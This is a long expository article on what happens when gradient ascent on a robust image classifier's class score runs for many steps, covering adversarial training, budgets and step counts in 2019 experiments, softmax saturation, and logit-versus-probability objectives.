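# What happens to images when a robust classifier's score is maximised for too long

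## What is gradient ascent on a robust classifier's score?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "fish" or "insect". Gradient ascent changes the picture to raise the score of one chosen class, while the network's weights stay fixed. Each step computes which small change to the pixels would raise that score fastest and makes that change, and the process then repeats on the new picture.

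Gradient ascent on an ordinary network's score makes poor pictures. The score climbs to near certainty, but a person sees only some added grain in the image. A robust classifier is trained so that small worst-case changes to an image do not change its answer. On such a classifier, the same procedure makes the image look more and more like the chosen class, even though the network was not trained to generate images. The effect became widely known in 2018 as a by-product of security research, and people have since used it to generate and edit images.

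### Images as points, scores as functions

A network receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. A picture from ImageNet, a much larger collection in 1,000 classes, has 150,528 numbers at the usual size of 224 × 224. Each image is therefore a point $x$ in the cube $[0,1]^D$, called pixel space, where $D$ is the length of the list.

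Unless stated otherwise, the distance between two images is the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their pixel values. For scale, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that two images of random pixels have an expected squared distance of $D/6$. Such images are about 23 apart at CIFAR-10 size and about 158 apart at ImageNet size.

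The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number $z_c(x)$ for each class $c$. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp z_c(x)}{\sum_j \exp z_j(x)}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one class out of ten leads the other nine by 5 each, its probability is about 0.94, and a lead of 10 raises it to about 0.9996. Training usually penalises wrong answers with the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

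To train a network, one computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights. The same calculation, back-propagation, also yields the derivative with respect to each pixel value. Together these derivatives form the gradient $\nabla_x$, a list of $D$ numbers with the same shape as the image. If $s(x)$ is the score and $\delta$ a small change to the image, then

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \nabla_x s(x) \cdot \delta$$

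The gradient is the direction in which a small change of a given length raises the image's score most. It is an accurate guide only near the current image, so the ascent has to proceed in steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

Two common choices for the score of a target class $t$ are its logit, $z_t$, and its log-probability, $z_t - \log \sum_j \exp z_j$. The log-probability can also rise because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) therefore chose the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they used ascent to visualise what an ImageNet network had learnt. They also tried the probability and got less prominent images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, likewise found the images more visually compelling with the logit than with the cross-entropy. Many papers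 nevertheless describe gradient descent on the cross-entropy of the target label, which is the same as gradient ascent on its log-probability.

### One step of projected gradient ascent

The ascent starts from a seed image $x_0$, which may be a photograph or a random pattern. It uses a step length $\alpha$ and, optionally, a norm budget $\varepsilon$, the greatest distance the image may move from the seed. Each step from the current image $x_k$ goes as follows.

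1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_x s_t(x_k)$ and move along it: $x' = x_k + \alpha\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$.
2. If $x'$ lies further than $\varepsilon$ from the seed, pull it back along a straight line to the edge of the budget: $x' \leftarrow x_0 + \varepsilon\,(x' - x_0)/\lVert x' - x_0 \rVert_2$.
3. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still an image. This gives $x_{k+1}$.

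The second and third operations together form the projection. Clipping cannot push the image back over its budget as long as the seed lies in the cube.

Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step the same length before projection, however steep the score is, so $n$ steps can move the image at most $n\alpha$ from its seed. When the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) instead of the Euclidean distance, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so that every value moves by the same amount.

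Without a budget, there is no second operation, and the run has to be stopped either after a fixed number of steps or when the score reaches a threshold. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, start from random noise, follow the gradient of the log-probability, clip to the cube, and stop when the probability of the target class passes 0.9.

### Adversarial training

Researchers used gradient ascent to attack classifiers before they used it to generate images with robust ones. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker finds the alteration by running gradient ascent on the loss for the correct label, within a small limit on how much the image can change.

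Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues asked instead for weights that make the loss small at the worst point near each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

For the inner maximum, an attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the trainer then chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two for each batch of images, running a few steps of projected gradient ascent on the loss to find harmful perturbations and then taking an ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their original labels.

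It was not obvious that this would work, since the inner problem has many peaks and gradient methods find only local ones. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart in pixel space but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. Training against this attack therefore also protected against a wide range of other gradient-based attacks.

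Adversarial training protects a network against attacks but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measured both effects on CIFAR-10. A standard network classified 92.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 8.8% once an attacker could move each image by a distance of about 0.31. An adversarially trained network classified 88.4% of the unaltered images and 68.7% of the attacked images correctly.

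The maximum in the formula runs over a small ball around each training image. The formula doesn't constrain the network outside these balls, so a robust classifier's scores far from its training images are extrapolations. For ImageNet-sized pictures, Tsipras and colleagues trained with a Euclidean radius of 1. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about a quarter of one per cent of the brightness range. Training with a much larger radius would not solve the problem, because a large enough perturbation can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a fish, and the network would then be trained to label the fish "dog".

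### Noise on one network, features on the other

The best-known demonstration of what happens on standard networks is *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015). They produced images that no person could recognise, some resembling television static, that networks assigned to familiar classes with near-certain confidence. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 on a standard CIFAR-10 network that was almost 95% accurate on ordinary photographs. For all ten classes, the ascent from noise ended at an image that still looked like noise.

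Earlier work got better pictures from standard networks only by adding a term to the objective. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, subtracted a penalty proportional to the image's squared L2 norm, and got pictures with several aspects of a class visible at once.

A small model from Tsipras and colleagues shows why bare ascent could fail in this way. Suppose an "image" has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones, and its label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by a small amount $\eta$ toward the label. A classifier that ignores the strong feature and averages the weak ones is right more than 99% of the time once $\eta$ reaches $3/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weak features, that is a shift of only 0.03 each.

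This classifier is linear, so its gradient is its list of weights, which are zero for the strong feature and the same tiny amount for every weak one. Ascent therefore shifts 10,000 weak features slightly and leaves the strong one unchanged. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 is enough to make them typical of the opposite label, but this is so far below their natural noise that an observer looking at individual features would see only a little more noise. Adversarial training against an attacker who can make shifts of this size drives the weight on every weak feature to zero, so ascent can then raise the score only by changing the strong feature.

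Real images have no such list of features, but the pictures still come out as the model predicts. Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals. They started from test images and followed the gradient away from the correct class, without choosing which other class the image would end up in. They allowed much larger budgets than in training so that the changes would be visible.

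| Dataset | Training radius ($\ell_2$) | Radius for the pictures ($\ell_2$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 40 |

On standard networks the results looked like noisy versions of the starting image, while on robust networks they showed features of another class, and a person could often mistake them for members of it. The limit on how far an image could change was the same for all the networks compared, so it cannot explain the difference. When the gradients were displayed as pictures, those of robust networks followed edges and other visible structure in the image, while those of standard networks had no pattern that a person could see.

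Following a robust classifier's gradient towards a class makes the image look more like that class to people, a property Kaur and colleagues call perceptually aligned gradients. They also found it in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. This suggests that the property isn't specific to adversarial training. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) turned gradient ascent towards chosen classes into a general tool for producing images. More recently, the method in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide an image generator, on the ground that such gradients produce changes that make visual sense.

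The 2018 evidence for visual resemblance consists of pictures that readers can inspect, without a panel of human judges, and Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments on gradients exploratory. Robustness and the alignment of the gradients are also both matters of degree, and the starting image matters too. When Salvatore and colleagues started from pure noise, only their most robust networks produced anything recognisable, and then only for some classes, such as horse, dog and deer. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% produced only unrecognisable images.

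In 2019, Kaur and colleagues said the cause was unclear. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) summarises a later account by Srinivas and others, which starts from the data manifold, the thin, curved region of pixel space that natural images occupy. If a classifier is more robust to changes that lead off this region than to changes along it, its gradients have to lie roughly along the region, so a small step turns one plausible image into another. The argument concerns directions at the manifold, so it offers much less guidance about images that many steps have already moved away from it.

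### Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance

Judging thousands of images by eye is impractical, so researchers use automatic measures of quality. The two measures that appear often in this field use Inception-v3, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, to evaluate a set of images rather than individual ones.

The Inception Score (IS) is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big( \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(y)\big) \Big)$$

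where $p(y \mid x)$ is the list of class probabilities that Inception assigns to a generated image $x$, $p(y)$ is the average of these lists over all generated images, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one list differs from another. The score is high when Inception labels each image confidently and the images between them cover many classes. With 1,000 classes it runs from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better.

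The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced, uses the activations of a late layer of the network instead of its class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of these activations over the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are the same quantities for real images, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A smaller distance is better, since it means the generated images have, on average, similar features to real ones and vary in similar ways.

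The two can disagree, and for images made by ascent the disagreement is informative. IS involves no real images at all. It rewards confident classification, which is exactly what ascent on a classifier produces. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed how badly this can go. They took images of random pixels and ran 100 small gradient steps to raise Inception's own probability for each class in turn. The resulting images, which did not look realistic, scored 986 out of a possible 1,000. Real ImageNet photographs scored about 64 on one common version of the network. (IS values also shift with the version of Inception and the number of images per batch, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.)

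FID is harder to fool in this way because it compares the generated set with a real one. Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces in six ways, including blur, noise and black rectangles. FID rose steadily with the damage in every case, while IS sometimes stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. FID still misses some differences, because it compares only the averages and covariances of the features that Inception computes.

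### The missing stopping point

The model with one strong feature and many weak ones also illustrates what happens in long runs. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$ in its data. Ascent on the robust version's score first moves this feature from $-1$ to $+1$, which turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Because the score is linear, it has no peak at $+1$ and keeps rising as further steps take the feature to 2 and then to 10, values that no member of either class has.

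Real networks are far from linear, and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the linear model does not establish how these networks behave. In 2018, experimenters set a norm budget that kept the image within a chosen distance of a real photograph. The classifier itself did not impose this limit. What happens if the ascent continues past it?

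## How far did the original experiments run the ascent?

In 2019 six researchers at MIT, including Tsipras and Santurkar, published two papers in which they ran the ascent further than it had been run for the 2018 pictures. Some runs had a budget so large that it ruled out almost no image, while others stopped after 60 steps. The researchers described the results as realistic but did not measure how quality changed as a run grew longer.

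### From a class to an image

Santurkar and colleagues trained one robust classifier for each dataset, each a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network), and used it for every task on that dataset. The training budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 3 for ImageNet and 3.5 for the reduced ImageNet. They took 0.5 from earlier benchmarks and scaled it roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, which gives a factor of 7. The exact budget seems to matter little, since a CIFAR-10 network trained with twice the budget gave almost the same results.

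The ascent is deterministic, so the same seed and class always give the same picture. To get variety, Santurkar and colleagues drew a new random seed each time, sampling from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the real images in the class. Such a seed has the average colours of the class, and its pixels vary together as they do in real images, but it has no distinct object. The covariance matrix for full-size ImageNet images would have more than 22 billion entries, so they shrank the images by a factor of 4 before fitting the Gaussian, then enlarged each seed by repeating its pixels in blocks.

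From the seed, they ran the ascent on the log-probability of the target class. The other tasks use the same ascent with a different starting image or an extra term:

- For translation, they start from a photograph of one class, such as a horse, and raise the score of another, such as a zebra.
- For super-resolution, they start from a small picture enlarged to full size and allow only a small budget.
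- For inpainting, they replace a square patch of a photograph with its average colour, raise the score of the correct class, and penalise changes outside the patch.

The table gives their settings. The last two columns follow from the others by arithmetic.

| Task | Dataset | Budget ε | Steps × step size | Longest possible path | Budget can bind after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted examples | Reduced ImageNet | 300 | 500 × 1 | 500 | 300 steps |
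| Generation | CIFAR-10 | 30 | 60 × 0.5 | 30 | never |
| Generation | ImageNet and reduced ImageNet | 40 | 60 × 1 | 60 | 40 steps |
| Translation | ImageNet | 60 | 80 × 1 | 80 | 60 steps |
| Translation | Horse–zebra, apple–orange, summer–winter | 60 | 80 × 0.5 | 40 | never |
| Inpainting | Reduced ImageNet | 21 | 720 × 0.1 | 72 | 210 steps |
| Super-resolution | CIFAR-10, enlarged 7 times | 15 | 50 × 1 | 50 | 15 steps |
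| Super-resolution | Reduced ImageNet, enlarged 8 times | 8 | 40 × 1 | 40 | 8 steps |

(For inpainting and super-resolution, the appendix appears to have two column headings swapped, since 0.1 steps of size 720 would make no sense. The table puts them the right way round.)

The paper introduces the effect with the targeted examples. Each starts from a photograph and moves towards several other classes in turn.

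### Budgets and step counts

A budget can only matter if the steps, added together, are long enough to reach it.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance between two ImageNet-size images is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$, between an all-black image and an all-white one. An image that ended up 300 from its seed would have changed by a root-mean-square average of 0.77 per pixel value.

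For many seeds, no image lies as far away as 300. The most a pixel value $x$ can change without leaving the cube is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$. From a uniform mid-grey picture, the furthest corner of the cube is therefore only 194 away. For random pixels, the square of that largest change averages 7/12, so the furthest corner is about 296 away. Only a picture with many very dark or very bright pixels has images more than 300 away, and the ascent would have to push nearly every value to the opposite extreme to reach them. The distance limit therefore had practically no effect on the targeted examples, which ended because the experimenters had set the number of steps at 500.

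ImageNet generation had a much tighter distance limit of 40, which corresponds to an average change of about 0.10 per pixel value. Tsipras and colleagues had used the same radius for their 2018 pictures. An image moving in a straight line would reach this limit after 40 steps. The remaining 20 steps could still raise the score by moving the image along the surface of the ball around its seed, but they could not take it further from the seed.

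On CIFAR-10, 60 steps of 0.5 cover at most 30, which is exactly the budget, so the projection onto the ball never moved an image back. The cube is also much smaller at this image size, with a diagonal of about 55. In the same number of steps, a CIFAR-10 image could travel 54% of its cube's diagonal, compared with 10% for an ImageNet image.

The generation budget is 13 times the training budget on ImageNet, 60 times on CIFAR-10, and 86 times for the targeted examples. Most of the distance each budget allows is therefore outside the region where adversarial training directly constrained the classifier.

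These figures are upper limits on distance, and Santurkar and colleagues do not report how far their images moved. An image ends up closer to its seed than the length of its path if its steps change direction. If 500 steps of size 1 pointed in unrelated directions, they would move an image only about 22 from its seed. Steps towards a fixed class probably point in much more similar directions, but clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 also shortens some of them. The real distances for the targeted examples could lie almost anywhere between 22 and 300.

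### Step lengths in the released code

The arithmetic also assumes that a "step of size 1" has length 1. That would not hold for ordinary gradient ascent, where each step is the gradient multiplied by a constant and so shrinks wherever the score is nearly flat.

The robustness library, which the group built for these experiments and released, divides the gradient by its own length before each step when the budget is Euclidean. According to the library's guide, *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, the code for both 2019 papers uses the manipulations it describes. The steps have a fixed length, except for the effect of a constant of $10^{-10}$ added to the divisor to prevent division by zero. The image therefore keeps moving in full-length steps even when the target probability is close to 1 and the gradient has become very small.

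By default, the robustness library returns the image with the best loss found during the run, which may not be the last one. If the experiments kept this default, a published picture from a 500-step run could come from an earlier step. When the loss falls throughout the run, the image returned is the last one.

### Single features without an effective budget

The second 2019 paper removed the distance limit altogether. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the layer just before the logits. The activations in this layer form a list of numbers, the image's representation, and each logit is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Instead of raising the score of a class, the experimenters raised one activation at a time, starting from random photographs, noise or plain grey. They took 200 steps of size 1 with a budget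 of 1,000, more than twice the diagonal of the cube, so the budget could never bind. (The library also has an option called "unconstrained", but it takes ordinary gradient steps of varying length. A Euclidean budget of 1,000 keeps the steps at a fixed length and still imposes no limit.)

With robust networks, maximising a given activation produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, from different seeds. The test photographs with the highest values of that activation also showed the pattern, which is good evidence that the ascent had found something the network uses on ordinary images. With standard networks, the same procedure produced either images close to the seed or abstract patterns that were hard to make out.

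Engstrom and colleagues ran the ascent on their robust networks without regularisers, the extra terms or random transformations that earlier researchers had added to make such pictures look more natural. They argued that a regulariser makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network and how much from the experimenter's idea of a good image. When they jittered and rotated the images during ascent on VGG16, a standard network known for good visualisations, the results were still much harder to recognise than those from the robust network. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) later obtained recognisable pictures without robust training by running the ascent at many resolutions at once on CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

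These experiments show that 200 steps of ascent without a distance limit can leave a picture recognisable. But the standard was whether a person could identify a pattern, and a picture covered in vivid stripes meets that standard without looking like a photograph.

The longest runs in the two papers had 10,000 steps of size 1, again with a budget of 1,000. In these, Engstrom and colleagues tried to recover a target photograph from its representation. They started from another photograph or from noise and changed it to bring its representation closer to the target's. With the robust network, the results resembled the target, even for classes absent from the network's training data. When they repeated this with smaller budgets, the image matched the target's representation closely only if the budget was still far larger than the one used in training.

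So a large number of steps does not by itself ruin an image. But the distance minimised here cannot fall below zero, and at least one real photograph, the target, reaches zero exactly. A class logit has no built-in maximum, and there is no particular photograph at which its ascent would stop.

When editing photographs, Engstrom and colleagues stopped the ascent as soon as the chosen activation exceeded every other activation in the representation. They used this rule, which they describe as a heuristic, to preserve the content of the original photograph.

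### Failures in the published pictures

The original papers show some failures. Santurkar and colleagues divide their inpainting errors into two kinds. Some filled-in regions differ from the original but fit the rest of the scene, so a viewer who had not seen the original might accept them. Others look clearly wrong to a person. Every ascent used the correct class label and a penalty on changes outside the patch, so a high score for the right class did not guarantee a plausible patch.

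A second failure came from a network trained to tell horses from zebras, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget instead of a Euclidean one. The network seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and translating zebras into horses did not work as intended. Santurkar and colleagues attribute such errors to tasks that are too simple. If the background is enough to separate two classes, training does little to make the network learn what the animals look like. They recommend richer training data. A shorter run would not have helped here, because the gradient pointed towards the wrong feature from the start.

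The super-resolution pictures have visible square blocks left over from the crude enlargement of the starting image, because the ascent changed that image too little. Artefacts can therefore result from a short run as well as a long one.

### What the experiments left untested

Santurkar and colleagues call their generated images diverse and realistic. They had some grounds for this, since they showed random samples, but their automatic measures of quality gave conflicting results. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers were also divided. One enjoyed the paper but found many of the submitted images very noisy and thought some looked like blends of several pictures. Another thought the word "realistic" was "a bit bombastic" and did not think the pictures came close to those of the best generators at the time.

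The same reviewer objected that the submission did not compare robust networks with standard ones, although adversarial training was supposed to be the main reason the method worked. The reviewer also objected that it did not test the specially fitted seeds, which could account for part of the image quality. Engstrom and colleagues partly answer both objections, because they ran standard and robust networks from the same seeds and obtained consistent features from several kinds of seed. But their experiments concern single activations, so it is still unclear how much the Gaussian seeds contributed to whole generated images.

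Neither paper explains how the step counts were chosen. Santurkar and colleagues say that their method needs no fine-grained tuning, but the appendix note they cite covers only the training of the classifiers. They may have picked 60 steps because the pictures looked best there, or because 60 was enough. Without results at 30, 120 or 1,000 steps, a reader cannot tell whether generation stopped before, near or after the peak of quality.

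The two sets of pictures from the reduced ImageNet come closest to a comparison of run lengths. The targeted examples had up to 500 steps and almost no distance limit, and Santurkar and colleagues judged that they resembled members of the target classes. The generated samples had 60 steps and a distance budget of 40. But the targeted examples started from photographs and the generated samples from Gaussian seeds, so we can't separate the effect of run length from that of the starting point.

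## What happens to the score when the ascent continues?

The 2019 experimenters fixed the number of steps in advance. If they had continued, the outcome would have depended on which score they were raising and how they set the step length. Santurkar and colleagues raised the log-probability of the target class. Unlike the target's logit, which has no upper limit, this score cannot exceed 0, because no probability exceeds 1. Its gradient shrinks as the score approaches that limit.

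### How the log-probability flattens

The gradient of the second term in $\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j \exp z_j$ is an average of all the logits' gradients, each weighted by the probability of its class:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \nabla_x z_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

The sum includes the target class itself. Moving the target's term out of the sum gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = (1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla_x z_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

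The weights $q_j$ add up to 1 and describe how the rival classes share the remaining probability, so the expression in large brackets is the gradient of the target's logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the rival classes' logits. The factor in front of it, $1-p_t$, shrinks as $p_t$ rises, but the expression itself has no general tendency to shrink.

Suppose there are ten classes, and the target's logit leads nine equal rivals by $m$. Then $1-p_t = 9/(e^m+9)$. This factor is 0.55 at a lead of 2, 0.057 at 5, 0.0004 at 10, and about 2 in 100 million at 20. If the bracket's length stays the same, the gradient is about 30 million times weaker at a lead of 20 than at a lead of 2. Saturation is the state in which the target probability is so near 1 that the gradient of the log-probability almost vanishes.

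When saturation sets in depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by the same constant leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but brings the probabilities closer together. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated the effect of scale in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, using a CIFAR-10 network that seemed to resist attack. Limited numerical precision had rounded almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient to zero, which left the attack without a useful gradient. Once they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. Saturation occurs at the start of an attack on a correctly classified photograph, but near the end of an ascent towards a new class.

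### Plain steps and normalised steps

Plain steps, which are not divided by the gradient's length, shrink as the gradient shrinks. The table shows the size of this effect in the ten-class example. It assumes that moving the image a given distance always adds the same amount to the lead, and that both kinds of ascent raise the lead from 0 to 5 in 100 steps.

| Lead | $1-p_t$ | Plain steps needed | Normalised steps needed |
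|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 13 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | about 11,500 | 200 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | about 250 million | 400 |

With plain steps, once the lead is large, each further unit of lead takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The lead could still grow a great deal, but that growth would barely raise the log-probability, so the image nearly stops changing and someone watching it might think it had reached a peak.

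With normalised steps, as in the 2019 code, the division cancels the factor $1-p_t$. Only the direction of the bracket is left, and the bracket is itself the gradient of a simple quantity:

$$M = z_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} \exp z_j$$

$M$ is the target's lead over all its rivals combined. In exact arithmetic, normalised ascent on the log-probability follows the same path as normalised ascent on $M$, which doesn't level off when the probability nears 1. The reported probability may stay at 1.000 for hundreds of steps while $M$ keeps growing, so saturation alone would not have stopped the 500-step runs of 2019.

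Limited precision changes this at very large leads. The divisor in the released code includes a constant of $10^{-10}$, which shortens the steps as the lead grows. If the gradient of the lead has length 1, a step has 99% of its full length at a lead of 20, 56% at 25 and less than 1% at 30, so the run eventually stalls.

Rounding can also change the direction of a step. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for this kind of work, the target probability in the ten-class example rounds to exactly 1 at a lead of 20. The target's term then drops out of the computed gradient. Each rival still has a probability of about 2 in a billion, which the computer can represent, so the rivals' terms remain. Normalisation scales these terms up to a full-length step, all of which goes towards lowering the rivals' logits. Santurkar and colleagues do not report logits, so it is unclear whether any of their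 runs reached this point.

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes the stronger claim that once the network confidently predicts the target class, the cross-entropy loss can generate no further gradient signal. This describes plain steps fairly well in practice, but with normalised steps it is true only after rounding has reduced every term in the gradient to zero.

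Regardless of the softmax, a run with fixed-length steps can also stop improving because the steps are too long and jump over a nearby peak. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of a standard attack on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with seven different fixed step sizes, and the loss levelled off below the best value they could find. Their method reached higher values by halving the step whenever progress stalled and restarting from the best image so far. These attacks had small budgets, but the same overshooting can happen in a long ascent, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the image is at a maximum.

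### Raising the logit instead

The simplest way to avoid saturation is to raise the target's logit directly. Its gradient is $\nabla_x z_t$, which has no factor that depends on the probability.

Most measurements of the difference come from research on targeted attacks, in which an attacker alters an image using one network and hopes that a second, unseen network will also assign it to the chosen class. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, point out that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit is $-1+p_t$, which approaches zero as the target's probability $p_t$ approaches 1, whereas the gradient of a logit loss is always $-1$. Earlier attackers had typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks need many more steps, and that attacks using the logit loss could keep improving as steps were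 added.

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits during attacks on a standard ResNet-50, averaging over 50 images. With cross-entropy, the target's average lead over its 20 closest rivals rose quickly and then stalled at around 10, after which the target's logit and its rivals' logits fell together. When they maximised the target's logit instead, both the logit and the lead kept growing. Dividing all the logits by 20 before computing the cross-entropy had much the same effect. In the ten-class example, this reduces a lead of 20 to 1, where $1-p_t$ is still 0.77.

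Weng and colleagues attribute the stall to the softmax, but something else in the attack probably contributed. Attacks of this kind use the sign of the gradient, so their steps do not get shorter as the gradient fades, and full-length steps in the right direction should keep widening the lead. The networks were also not robust, and the attack budgets were small, so the curves illustrate the two scores but do not show how a robust classifier behaves far from the seed.

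They also found that raising the target's logit substantially raised the logits of other classes. The target's logit can rise because its lead over the other classes widens or because all the logits rise together. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities, and therefore the cross-entropy loss, unchanged, so training with that loss puts no direct constraint on the logits' common level. Raising this level can increase the score when the ascent is on the target's logit, but not when it is on the log-probability.

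Although the logit has its own weakness, people who make pictures have generally preferred it. Simonyan and colleagues chose it because lowering the rival classes' logits also raises the target's probability. In the gradient of the log-probability, the target's logit has weight $1-p_t$, and each rival's logit is weighted by that rival's probability. The rivals' probabilities also add up to $1-p_t$, so throughout the ascent the log-probability puts as much total weight on lowering the rivals' logits as on raising the target's. If the target is a dog, the ascent removes evidence of cats and horses as well as adding evidence of a dog.

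*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on using optimisation to show what parts of a network respond to, also reports better-looking images from logits. It gives the same explanation but adds that the softmax may be hard to optimise through. A version of the calculation that is numerically easier to optimise didn't seem to help, which counts somewhat against this second explanation. The article notes that the probability becomes a sound objective when a generative model keeps the images natural.

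### A maximum with no photograph attached

The logit doesn't saturate, but it can't rise without limit, because a continuous function on the closed, bounded cube of pixel values has a maximum. The definition of a logit doesn't require that maximum to be at or near a natural image.

A linear logit is highest when every pixel value with a positive weight is 1 and every one with a negative weight is 0. Each colour channel of each pixel is then either fully on or fully off, which is true of very few photographs. A deep network's logit is not linear in the pixels, so its maximum may lie elsewhere, but ordinary training includes no step that would move that maximum towards a photograph.

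The logit is, however, linear in the activations of the layer before it. *S⁴ST* (2024), also on targeted attacks, writes it as $z_t = w_t \cdot \phi + b_t$, where $\phi$ is the vector of activations and $w_t$ the vector of class weights. The product $w_t \cdot \phi$ equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. An image can therefore gain logit by turning its activations towards the class weights, or by enlarging activations that already point roughly in that direction. Turning can add nothing more once the vectors are parallel, but the activations can keep growing as far as the pixel limits and the earlier layers of the network allow.

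Weng and colleagues blocked the second route by maximising only the cosine, which cannot exceed 1. Their attacks transferred better to other networks. They did not test whether the images looked more realistic, and an image can have a high cosine without being a photograph.

### Logits as energies

Another way to compare the two scores treats the classifier as a rough model of which images are likely. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed this reading, and Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, applied it to images made by ascent. They define two energies:

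$$E(x,y) = -z_y(x), \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp z_k(x)$$

An energy is the negative of a log-density up to a constant, so low energy means that the model treats something as likely. $E(x,y)$ concerns the image $x$ together with the label $y$, and $E(x)$ concerns the image alone. The cross-entropy loss is the difference between them:

$$-\log p_y(x) = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers $E(x,y)$, which makes the image a more likely example of the class. But it also favours a higher $E(x)$, which makes the image less likely overall. Raising the logit lowers $E(x,y)$ alone.

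These energies are useful only if they reflect real images to some extent. Zhu and colleagues tracked them during adversarial training, over 50 passes through the training data. Each attack raised $E(x,y)$ for a training image, and the next weight update lowered it again. They argue that this repeated correction makes $E(x,y)$ low and flat around real images. The updates had no consistent effect on $E(x)$, which fits the fact that cross-entropy doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit.

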